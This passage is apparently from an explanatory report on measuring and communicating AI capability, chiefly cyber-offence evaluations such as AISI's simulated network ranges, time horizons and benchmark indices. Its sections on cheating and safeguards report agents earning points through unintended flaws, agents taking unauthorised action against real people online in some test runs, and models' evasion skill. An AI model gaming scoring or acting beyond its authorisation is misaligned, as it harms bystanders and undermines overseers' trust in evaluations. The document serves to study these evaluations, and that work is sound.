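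Their reliability score combines three qualities. Consistency means behaving the same way on repeated runs, robustness means coping with reworded instructions and technical faults, and predictability means that a model's stated confidence matches its results. Newer models were better at judging how often they were right, but many still struggled with reworded instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

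A small gain in this score does not mean a small gain in pass^k. To measure whether results are consistent, the researchers ran each task five times, found the success rate p̂, and averaged this quantity over all tasks:

(2p̂ − 1)²

A model's consistency on a task equals 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half of the time. Suppose an old model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, so its average consistency is 1. A new model still always solves the first half, and solves the others half of the time. The average success rate rises from 50% to 75%, but average consistency falls from 1 to 0.5. Nobody who relied on the old model is worse off, because the new one is at least as likely to succeed on each task.

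The consistency score also includes how similar the agent's actions and costs are from run to run. An auditor may care about that, but a customer who gets the right refund every time probably won't. The overall score therefore helps in deciding whether an agent's behaviour is steady enough to supervise, but it is a poor measure of how likely the agent is to get a task right every time.

Pass^k can improve faster than pass@1 once a model is right most of the time. If attempts are independent and pass@1 rises seven percentage points, from 90% to 97%, pass^4 rises 23 points, from 66% to 89%. Whether reliability lags behind capability therefore depends on the measure, and on whether a model is learning new tasks or getting steadier at old ones. The study by Rabanser and colleagues is good evidence that more capable agents do not automatically become more consistent. But it used only two benchmarks,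 each with a single harness, and the newest models it tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To find out whether the models of late 2026 are becoming more consistent, testers would have to run the same tasks many times on each new generation and publish pass^k alongside pass@1.

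## How gains in cyber offence were measured

Cyber offence is one of the few fields in which testers have run the same tasks on several generations of AI models. They have reported large gains in time horizons, in completed attacks on simulated networks, and in an index that combines many benchmarks. Sceptics have also offered explanations for these gains that don't rely on models failing simple tasks, such as leaked answers and bigger budgets.

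### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, introduced time horizons to measure how well models do software engineering. Its testers fit this curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here σ is the logistic curve, t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a β of 0.6, a model would succeed on 65% of tasks half as long as its horizon and 35% of tasks twice as long.

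This is the two-parameter model of item response theory, with log₂ h as the ability, log₂ t as the difficulty and the same discrimination for every task. Because METR fixes the difficulties in advance from human working times, it can measure one AI model on its own, and the results for old models don't change when new ones are tested. But it has to assume that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

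A time horizon also depends on the success rate testers require. With a β of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of three hours would have an 80% horizon of 36 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the method to the institute's narrow cyber tasks and also calculates a doubling time from METR's software results. The Decoder gives the figures for Lyptus Research.

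| Tester and period | Tasks | Success rate | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | Cyber offence | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Cyber offence | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | Cyber offence | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, estimate of February 2026 | Cyber offence | 80% | 4.7 months |
| METR, since late 2024 | Software | 80% | 4.2 months |

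Horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year if they double every 8 months, and almost sixfold if they double every 4.7 months. AISI recalculated its February estimate leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend does not depend on any single model.

Lyptus Research's longer trend runs from a horizon of 30 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, to about three hours in early 2026. That is about eight and a half doublings in seven years. GPT-2 could score at all because some of the tasks are tiny, such as turning a plain-English instruction into a single computer command.

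Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in spring 2026, did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI does not know whether they mark a new trend or a one-off jump, and its tasks are too short to tell. Only six of them take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. When a model never fails the longest tasks, there is no drop in its success rate to fit the curve to, so its true time horizon could be anywhere above the length of those tasks.

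The human times are another source of error. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. A uniform error would not affect the trend. If experts were really twice as fast as AISI thinks, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would matter more. Suppose that whenever AISI rates one task as twice as long as another, it really takes only 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). Each apparent doubling would then be 0.8 of a real one, and the doubling time would be 5.9 months instead of 4.7, which is still very fast.

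### Attacks on simulated networks

The narrow tasks test one skill at a time. To test a whole attack, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper on the same range, estimates 14 hours, which shows that such estimates are rough.

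In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI later tested GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development). By December, AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research.

| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
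| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are enough to show that a model can complete an attack, but too few to rank models of similar ability. If two equally good models had ten runs each and nine successes between them, the successes would split six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time.

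Counting steps instead of complete runs gives more detail, but some steps take longer than others. The best run by any model up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. By the paper's estimate, those 22 steps would have taken an expert about six of the 14 hours needed for all 32, or 43%.

AISI left a weak route for models to find through its earlier ranges, but not through Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models received only an objective, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

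Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones, but how much harder is unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed on Zero Energy and the other two models always succeeded, so the range's difficulty could lie anywhere between GPT-5.6 Sol's ability and theirs. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its failures do not prove that the attack was beyond it.

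### What Zero Energy left out

The safeguards that AISI switched off make a large difference. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that, with them on, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get around its restrictions on cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own tests, and determined attackers may find methods that the tests don't cover.

Safeguards are less effective on models whose weights anyone can download, because users can run them without the developer's filters. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that one such model, GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 narrow cyber tasks as the best models released four months before it. It is unknown whether open models will catch up as quickly on something like Zero Energy.

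The simulated company also had no person or AI system watching for the attack or responding to it, only automatic protection on its computers. The results therefore don't show whether the models could stay hidden. Zorz adds that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users, that one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and that the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Some of these conditions made the attack easier, but others may have made it harder, since a larger and messier network offers more ways in.

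The most important flaw was a mistake in the network's setup that let the models reach internal systems meant to be closed to them at the start. They had no login details, but in effect they began as attackers who already had a foothold inside. Zero Energy therefore shows what the models can do from a foothold, but gives little evidence of how often they could gain one. If a model could get in from outside only one time in five, its overall success rate would be 20% even if it always succeeded from then on. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

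The institute regards the result as a minimum because better tools, bigger budgets or human help could improve it. That is reasonable for networks like this one, which had no defenders, but the result might be lower on a defended network.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks using a version of the method behind Epoch's general index. The leading models' scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had the score that this trend predicted for November, which put it about seven months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap, the evidence that Mythos was better than GPT-5.5 is weaker than the evidence that both were ahead of the trend.

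Epoch AI read some of the index's scores off published charts and took others from developers' own reports. Some benchmarks count a single attempt, while others give credit for one success in 8, 12 or 16 attempts. Retries help inconsistent models more than consistent ones, so the lenient rule can distort comparisons between models instead of making a benchmark easier for all of them equally. Not all the omissions favour Mythos. The newer Mythos checkpoint was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI had to leave that result out because AISI had not published the average number of steps.

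Nearly all the benchmarks test attack skills, and most of them measure how well a model exploits a flaw. The index is therefore a much weaker measure of how well a model finds flaws.

### Could the models have memorised the solutions?

A model can solve a security task because the answer was in its training data. Leaked answers act like a guessing floor under hard items, and that floor may rise as newer models train on newer data. Leaks alone could therefore make scores on a fixed benchmark rise over time. This problem could affect several benchmarks in Epoch AI's index. Cybench takes its tasks from public competitions, CyberGym uses 1,507 historical flaws, and SCONE-Bench consists of 405 smart contracts (programs that handle cryptocurrency) that somebody had already exploited.

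GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in one part of a web browser, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memory of the older flaws could explain much of that gap, but so could difficulty, since the benchmark was rebuilt because the old version no longer separated the strongest models. To tell the two explanations apart, testers could run both versions on an older model that had seen neither set of flaws. If the new flaws are harder, that model should also score lower on them.

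Even so, 39% on recent flaws is a high score for tasks whose solutions the model is unlikely to have seen. Zero Energy is better evidence, because the models solved it the first time AISI used it and it had no planted route, so there was no official solution to leak. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", which AISI had not seen before. The models surely drew on knowledge of computer security from their training, as any human expert would, but that is different from recalling a memorised answer.

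### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the highest possible mark. Saturation is a problem in cyber testing. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that Armadin's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*).

Benchmark saturation usually hides progress. Suppose two models have abilities of 6 and 8. On an item with a difficulty of 3, the Rasch formula gives them success rates of 95% and 99%, which look almost the same. On an item with a difficulty of 7, the rates are 27% and 73%. This helps explain why some people saw no difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in spring 2026, since many of the benchmarks they used were nearly saturated. The gap became clear on newer tests that were not close to saturated.

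Saturation can exaggerate progress, because near the top of a benchmark a capability index depends heavily on the maximum score assumed. If a model scores 94% on a benchmark where 100% is possible, the logistic curve places it 2.8 units above the benchmark's difficulty. If 5% of the tasks are faulty and the maximum is therefore 95%, the curve places it 4.5 units above. Epoch AI had to estimate the maximum for two benchmarks. It chose 65% for ExploitGym, because many of the software flaws in it can't give an attacker full control, and found that any figure from 50% upwards gave similar results. It chose 95% for CyberGym, but suspects that this is still too high.

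The gains also appear on tests that are far from saturated. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on CyScenarioBench, in which a model must carry out a whole attack. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 59%. Irregular works closely with the companies whose models it tests, but its results agree with AISI's.

Slater's deeper complaint was that the tests cover only the basics and are "very far away" from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. This is an objection to their validity, or whether they measure what people want to know. Slater made it months before Zero Energy, which partly addresses it by using a hardened network, but the objection still applies to networks with defenders.

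### Cheating on the tasks

A program does the scoring in most cyber tests, so an agent can sometimes earn the points without doing what the designers intended. In CyberGym, a model is supposed to crash a piece of software by using one particular flaw. According to Epoch AI, the instructions don't make it clear that other flaws are off limits, and Anthropic has reported that leading models can crash the software more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts. Finding a different flaw also takes skill, but not the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. ExploitGym addresses this by using a language model to judge whether the agent used the right flaw, although the judge can make mistakes.

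Agents can also act outside the test environment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber challenge. An agent with internet access might find help or answers online, so testers have to read the records of successful runs before counting them.

AISI had switched off internet access on Zero Energy. A run counted as solved only if the model obtained a specific administrator's credential, which is practically impossible to guess, from the research part of the network. The models benefited from the mistake in the network's setup, but real attackers also use unexpected openings. Although the mistake changed what the test measured by removing the first stage of the attack, the rest of the attack was still genuine.

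### Two versions of Mythos

Some of the dispute over Mythos came from a mix-up. Epoch AI found that people were comparing GPT-5.5 with two versions of Mythos Preview. One was an early internal checkpoint that performed very close to GPT-5.5 on cyber benchmarks, so people who had looked at that version were right to see no great difference. The other was much stronger, and Anthropic gave it in April to its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

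On 30 April, AISI published a comparison in which GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest set of tasks and Mythos averaged 68.6%, according to Digital Today. In AISI's tests, the newer Mythos checkpoint had twice as many complete runs on The Last Ones as the earlier one. The runs were few, so the difference could be luck, but the April version also scored clearly higher than the early one on Epoch AI's index, which draws on many more tasks.

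This objection is therefore correct about some of the comparisons, and correcting the mistake makes the gain larger.

### More money spent on searching

Newer models may also look better because people spend more on running them. Larger token budgets raise scores, so a fair comparison has to keep the budget fixed. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* does this for The Last Ones. With ten million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget tenfold, to 100 million tokens, improved results by at most 59%, far less than the change of model did. Some models' tokens cost more than others', so equal token budgets can still mean unequal spending, but the difference in price is unlikely to explain a gain of that size.

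AISI's time horizons also use a fixed budget for each task. On Zero Energy, the newer of the two successful models was cheaper. Higher spending is therefore a poor explanation for the gains in these controlled tests.

It is a much better explanation for the number of flaws that companies have found. Finding a flaw means noticing a weakness in software, while exploiting it means working out how to use that weakness to make the software do something it shouldn't. An attacker needs to do both, but the evidence for progress is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

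In April 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 monthly average, and in May 262% more. Some of the increase may have come from more searching, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing. If the number of flaws found is proportional to spending, then spending 3.6 times the 2025 monthly average would explain the May increase without any improvement in the models. Nobody has published what the organisations spent, so these totals can't be used to measure how much the models improved.

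Security fixes to the Firefox browser partly separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that Firefox's developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. The figure rose to about 65 in February and March, when they were using a new harness with Claude Opus 4.6, and to 423 in April, when they added Mythos. Wiblin concludes that the harness and the model both made a large difference. The estimates are rough, and the amount of searching probably changed too.

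Mythos Preview had much more modest results on the programming library curl, where it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its developers had already checked it with several AI tools. Its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems any better than earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws. Alternatively, curl may have had few flaws left for any tool to find. Testers could distinguish between these explanations by hiding new flaws in copies of well-checked code and giving each model the same budget to look for them.

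The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic presented as Mythos's discoveries. This suggests that Mythos's ability to find flaws was not entirely new. But recognising a flaw in a passage the tester has already picked out may be much easier than finding it in a large body of code.

The comparison is clearer for exploiting flaws. In Anthropic's tests on one version of Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits and Mythos produced 181. Epoch AI's index, which mostly measures this skill, is consistent with this result. The ability to write exploits also makes a model's searches for flaws more useful, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Developers then waste less time on false alarms, even if the model doesn't notice more flaws than its predecessors.

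### Which claims hold up

The evidence supports the claim that leading models became much better at cyber offence between 2024 and the end of 2026, because the gains appear both when tasks and budgets are held fixed and on a network the models could not have seen before. The evidence also supports the claims that Mythos Preview brought a large jump in the ability to exploit flaws, and that both Astra models can take over a small, hardened network from a foothold when nobody is defending it.

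The exact rate of progress and the size of Mythos's improvement at finding flaws are much less certain. None of these tests shows that a model can break into any system it targets. Wiblin said in April that Mythos could break into almost any computer on Earth, but later withdrew the claim. A model that finds serious flaws in a system may still be unable to combine enough of them to get in, and some devices, such as iPhones, are especially hard to attack.

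The measured gains don't show how much harm will follow. An article from the think tank CEPA argues that the major cyber powers could probably already do what Mythos does, and that the model mainly lowers the cost. On that view, the biggest change will be for criminals and smaller states. Reports of real attacks fit this so far. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none exploit new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers often use cheap open models. Such attacks are evidence of harm, but they don't show whether the strongest models can do what AISI reports.

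A model's failure on an easy task in another domain is not evidence for any of these doubts. A model that miscounts the coffee mugs in DeepMind's test of easy questions would do so whether or not AISI had made a mistake in setting up its network, and whether or not Mozilla had spent more on looking for flaws in Firefox, so the likelihood ratio is 1 in both cases. Testers need tasks newer than the training data to check for memorised solutions, records of the runs to check for cheating, and equal budgets to rule out the effect of spending.

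Failures on easy cyber tasks are more relevant because they occur in the domain being measured. Irregular uses real software and hardware in its FrontierCyber benchmark and sorts the challenges by difficulty.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra failed more than a third of the easy challenges but solved more than a third of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at the first three levels. A few failures on easy challenges would have been good reason to doubt that GPT-6 Astra was a reliable attacker, but it would have been wrong to conclude from them that it couldn't solve the hard ones.

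## Reporting capability so that easy failures do not mislead

Irregular's results support a version of both "GPT-6 Astra can solve hard hacking challenges" and "GPT-6 Astra can't solve easy ones." These statements sound contradictory because people use "can" and "can't" for several claims that need different evidence. "Can" may mean that a model has done something once or that it does it reliably, and "can't" may mean that it occasionally fails or that it lacks the ability.

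| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has done it | One success that testers have checked | Signs that the success was not genuine, such as a leaked answer |
| The model does it reliably | A high success rate over many attempts, under the conditions of use | Failures, counted against the number of attempts |
| The model cannot do it | Many failures, although testers tried hard to make it succeed | One genuine success |

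A failure can refute only the claim of reliability. Later failures don't change the fact that a model has taken over a network once. How much a failure counts against reliability depends on the success rate claimed. A single failure refutes a claim that the model always succeeds. If the claimed rate is 95%, one failure in 20 attempts is expected, but four or more would happen less than 2% of the time.

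The hardest claim to support is that a model cannot do a task. A model that fails all of 12 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit below 1% would take about 370 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to the configuration tested. The AI Security Institute claimed only what the evidence supported when it wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy in any attempt.

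Developers also use weaker wording. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale of cyber risk. This meant that OpenAI no longer had good evidence that the model couldn't do what that level describes, not that anyone had seen the model do it.

### Naming the test behind a result

The safest way to report a result is to name the task, the configuration, the conditions, the number of attempts and the success rate. For Zero Energy, that might read:

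> A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, took control of the research part of a simulated company network in 12 of 12 runs. It had no human help and no internet access. It began with a foothold inside the network but no login details, and nobody was defending the network. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

A reader who has just watched ChatGPT get an errand wrong can accept all of this. It also prevents some mistakes that short reports make easy. The headline of EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) turns 12 attempts at one test into 12 tests. The 12 successes were all on one network, so they show that the model can repeat the attack, but not that it can succeed on different networks.

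Exact version names matter too. Thesis9 warns that the Sol model in AISI's test was GPT-5.6 Sol, not the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. Someone who reads only that "Sol failed" might conclude that GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's current cheaper model, is harmless, although OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical.

Such a statement is limited to one task, so it doesn't show how the model would do on a different network or on an unrelated task such as a tax return. It is also long, and readers may take "12 of 12" to mean certain success, although the true success rate could be as low as 74%.

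### One success and every success

When a task allows retries, a report can give both pass@k and pass^k. Kelly and colleagues do this for their exam of easy questions and call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap. Across the 18 models, the gap ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable to 80.1 for the least. When a model's gap is large, screenshots of right and wrong answers may both be typical of it.

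Most readers will understand "at least one success in four tries" and "four successes in four tries" more easily than symbols. Testers should give a reason for their choice of k, because changing it can make the same model look almost perfect or almost useless. A shop that wants software to read 200 invoices a day without a mistake should look at pass^200. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 99.9% of the time would get through such a day without an error 82% of the time. For an attacker, k should be the number of attempts they can afford and the defenders will allow, which testers can only guess.

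### A short profile with human reference points

A capability profile shows how a model's abilities differ across skills, which neither number does. The profile can be very short. Irregular, for example, reports average success rates for separate skills on its narrower cyber tasks.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
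| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra barely improved at evasion, or avoiding detection. The average of the three, which rises from 77% to 84%, would suggest moderate progress on all of them. Evasion matters most on a network with an active security team, which Zero Energy did not test. A company with good monitoring therefore learns more from the third line of this table than from the average.

Human reference points help readers judge what a percentage means. Morris and colleagues, for instance, calculated z-scores that put Gemini 2.5 Pro in about the top 3% of entrants in a mathematics competition and the bottom 16% of people on visual puzzles. Readers can see from those two figures that the model's abilities are uneven, without needing the jaggedness index.

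The reference group has to suit the question. Comparing a model with adults in general makes sense for everyday errands, but hardly any adults can write an exploit, so almost any success would look superhuman by that comparison. For skills such as cybersecurity, Morris and colleagues recommend comparing models with experts.

They also discuss whether a profile should list cognitive abilities, practical skills or the tasks people actually give to AI. Cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, make a manageable list of ten to twenty, but a user may not know which of them a task needs. Practical skills are easier to understand, but one European list of them has about 14,000 entries. Policymakers may find a list of actual tasks most useful, though those tasks change from year to year.

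### When a subscore is worth reporting

A profile can also mislead by presenting noise as a difference between skills. If each skill is scored on only a handful of tasks, a model may look weak at evasion only because it happened to get the harder ones. In 2008 the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed that a subscore on a school exam is worth reporting if it predicts the test-taker's true level in that skill better than the total score does. The same criterion applies to a model's profile.

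The true level is the average score someone would get over an endless supply of similar questions. Reliability, r, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences between test-takers instead of luck. The condition is:

r(subscore) > ρ² × r(total)

Here ρ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. The left side measures how well the subscore predicts the true level in the skill, and the right side measures how well the total predicts it. Suppose the total has a reliability of 0.95 and a tester wants to report evasion separately.

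| Evasion subscore | Its reliability | ρ | ρ² × r(total) | Worth reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, closely related to the total | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.86 | No |
| 10 tasks, more distinct | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.47 | Yes |
| 4 tasks, equally distinct | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.47 | No |

With only four evasion tasks, the total score would be a better guide to a model's evasion skill than the evasion subscore, even though evasion is a distinct ability. The remedy is to add tasks, because running the same four many times would remove the luck in the model's answers but not in the choice of tasks. The psychometrician Sandip Sinharay applied Haberman's test to many real exams and found that subscores usually needed about 20 questions and a fairly distinct skill to pass it.

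A tester can group questions by the abilities they draw on instead of by a benchmark's own labels. BenchMIRT, a method from the research institute Ai2, uses multidimensional item response theory to estimate which abilities each question draws on. The tester could then build subscores from those groups and apply Haberman's test to them.

Like the general factor, Haberman's test concerns only differences between test-takers, so a subscore for something that all models do badly, such as counting objects, can fail it. Testers can use the test to decide which subscores to compare between models, but they should report a weakness that all models share even if its subscore fails.

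### Item maps

Most people don't know what a score of 150 on a capability index means. School test scores have the same problem. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils, addresses it with item maps, which place sample questions along the scale, each at the score where a pupil is likely to answer it correctly. A parent who sees an average score can then look up what pupils at that level can do.

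"Likely" has to be defined as a specific probability. NAEP uses a 65% chance of success for questions with a written answer and 74% for multiple-choice questions with four options. The higher figure allows for guessing: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.65 ≈ 0.74.

A similar map for AI could use time horizons. On METR's curve, with the slope of 0.6 used earlier, a model has a 65% chance of completing a task about half as long as its 50% horizon. Each task therefore belongs on the map at a horizon of about twice the time an expert needs for it.

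| Task | Expert's time | Place on the map (50% horizon) |
|---|---|---|
| A small hacking puzzle | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| The Last Ones, by the shorter estimate | 14 hours | 29 hours |
| The Last Ones, by the longer estimate | 20 hours | 41 hours |

A reader who hears that a model has a two-hour horizon could see that it probably solves the small puzzle but is far from completing the full attack. The last two lines also show how uncertainty about the human time changes a task's position on the map. The position also depends on the chance of success that the tester chooses. Raising it from 65% to 80% would move the small puzzle from two hours to five.

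The map does not correctly predict failures on easy tasks. Counting a few mugs takes a person about five seconds, so the same formula would put the task at ten seconds and predict that a model with a horizon of ten hours would miscount only once in about 2,200 tries. Models with long horizons miscount far more often. A single map works only if all its tasks lie in one order of difficulty, so a tester needs separate maps for cyber tasks and pictures, and the picture map needs to include some of the easy items that models fail.

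Even within one field, human difficulty labels may put tasks in the wrong order for AI. On Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on those labelled easy than on those labelled hard. Testers could instead estimate difficulty from models' own success rates, but simulations by Jiang and colleagues suggest that an estimate based on a few models may shift considerably when new models are tested.

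### Forecasting the failures that will remain

A developer can also state in advance which easy failures it expects to continue. DeepMind's exam provides a basis, since most of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped least. A developer launching a model in December 2026 might write:

> We expect this model to keep miscounting objects in crowded pictures. We think there is a 70% chance that our best model a year from now will still miscount them in more than 2% of attempts. We expect slips in simple arithmetic to become rarer.

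The numbers here are invented, but an announcement in this form is more useful than a general warning that "AI makes mistakes". When somebody posts the miscounted mugs, the developer's claims about cyber skill look no worse, because the developer predicted that failure in the same announcement. If the model instead starts to fail simple arithmetic more often, everyone can see that the developer was wrong.

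Outsiders can grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast that a failure will continue scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it disappears. One forecast is little evidence of how well a developer predicts, but a developer that publishes ten at every launch will soon have a track record.

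Publicity can spoil a forecast, because developers train on failures that become famous. Kelly and colleagues have published about a fifth of their prompts, so a model could improve on those without getting better at counting in general. Forecasts should therefore use questions that remain secret. Forecasters also misjudge the pace of AI. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts of cyber ability upwards in 2026.

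### What testers and developers publish

AISI's post on Zero Energy comes close to the full statement above, including the conditions that made the attack easier. But its most quotable phrase, "a floor, not a ceiling", could mislead readers into thinking it also covers defended networks.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, appeared on 17 November. Thesis9 reports that the card rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical for cybersecurity and reserves the version with fewer refusals for approved security users, whom OpenAI continues to monitor. A rating like this is useful for deciding who gets access, but it does not describe ability precisely. A model can reach the Critical level either by developing working exploits for previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" or by carrying out a new kind of attack from start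 to finish on hardened targets. The definition does not specify how many systems count as many, or how often the model has to succeed.

"Hardened" is vague as well. Constantin reports that AISI found its results on a hardened network supported the Critical rating. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on other targets and concluded that it could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Irregular's toughest targets were better protected than AISI's network. Readers can't tell from the word alone whether they were, so it is better to describe the defences: which updates the machines had, whether anyone was watching, and where the attacker started.

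Morris and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, alludes to models' uneven capabilities and calls for broader testing methods to capture their risks. The 2026 edition describes capabilities as jagged and acknowledges that leading systems still fail some simple tasks. This is accurate, and it warns policymakers against judging a model by one example. But a minister can't tell from a general remark about unevenness which abilities are dangerous and which are unreliable. Morris and colleagues propose that policymakers follow profiles over time to see which abilities are growing fastest.

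Better wording can't make up for a poor test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reports on a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which 29 experts found patterns in the choice of tasks and scoring that undermine claims based on the results. Its eight recommendations include defining the ability in question, using statistics to compare models, and analysing the errors. Error analysis would help most with easy failures. If a benchmark reports only "96% correct", readers may assume the errors are random when nearly all of them involve pictures.

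### How readers understand scores

Few experiments have tested how the public understands AI benchmark scores or capability statements. The experiments on generalising from examples showed people individual answers rather than published results, so they can't establish which form of report works best.

The available evidence is mostly testers' experience. METR (2026), written by one of the main time-horizon researchers, describes common misreadings. Many people overstate how precise the measurements are. Others think a model's time horizon is how long it can work alone, but it refers to the amount of human work the model can do. This mistake is easy to make with Zero Energy, where the published hours are the model's own working time. A 15.4-hour run does not mean a 15.4-hour time horizon, since a faster model would have a shorter run without having a shorter horizon.

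Research in other fields suggests how large the problem could be. In the 1990s, Ronald Hambleton and Sharon Slater interviewed 59 policymakers and educators about a summary of NAEP results. Many misread the tables, although they were the kind of readers it was written for. In 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Most in New York chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. In the four European cities, the most popular answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time.

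The people in Gigerenzer's study understood the number but not what it was a percentage of. "A 59% success rate at hacking" has the same ambiguity. It could mean that the model breaks into 59% of networks, that 59% of its attempts on one network succeed, or that it gets 59% of the way through each attack. "It succeeded in 59 of 100 attempts on these tasks" avoids the ambiguity and is only a few words longer.

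An experiment on AI reports would be cheap. Researchers could show one group a normal headline and another a full statement of the same result, then ask both groups whether the public version of the model could do the reported task today, how often it succeeded, and whether it could count objects in a picture. If 40% of the first group and 50% of the second answered correctly, about 400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The question about counting matters because a report could correct readers' understanding of a model's cyber skill but lead them to overrate its ability to interpret images.

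### Rewriting a headline

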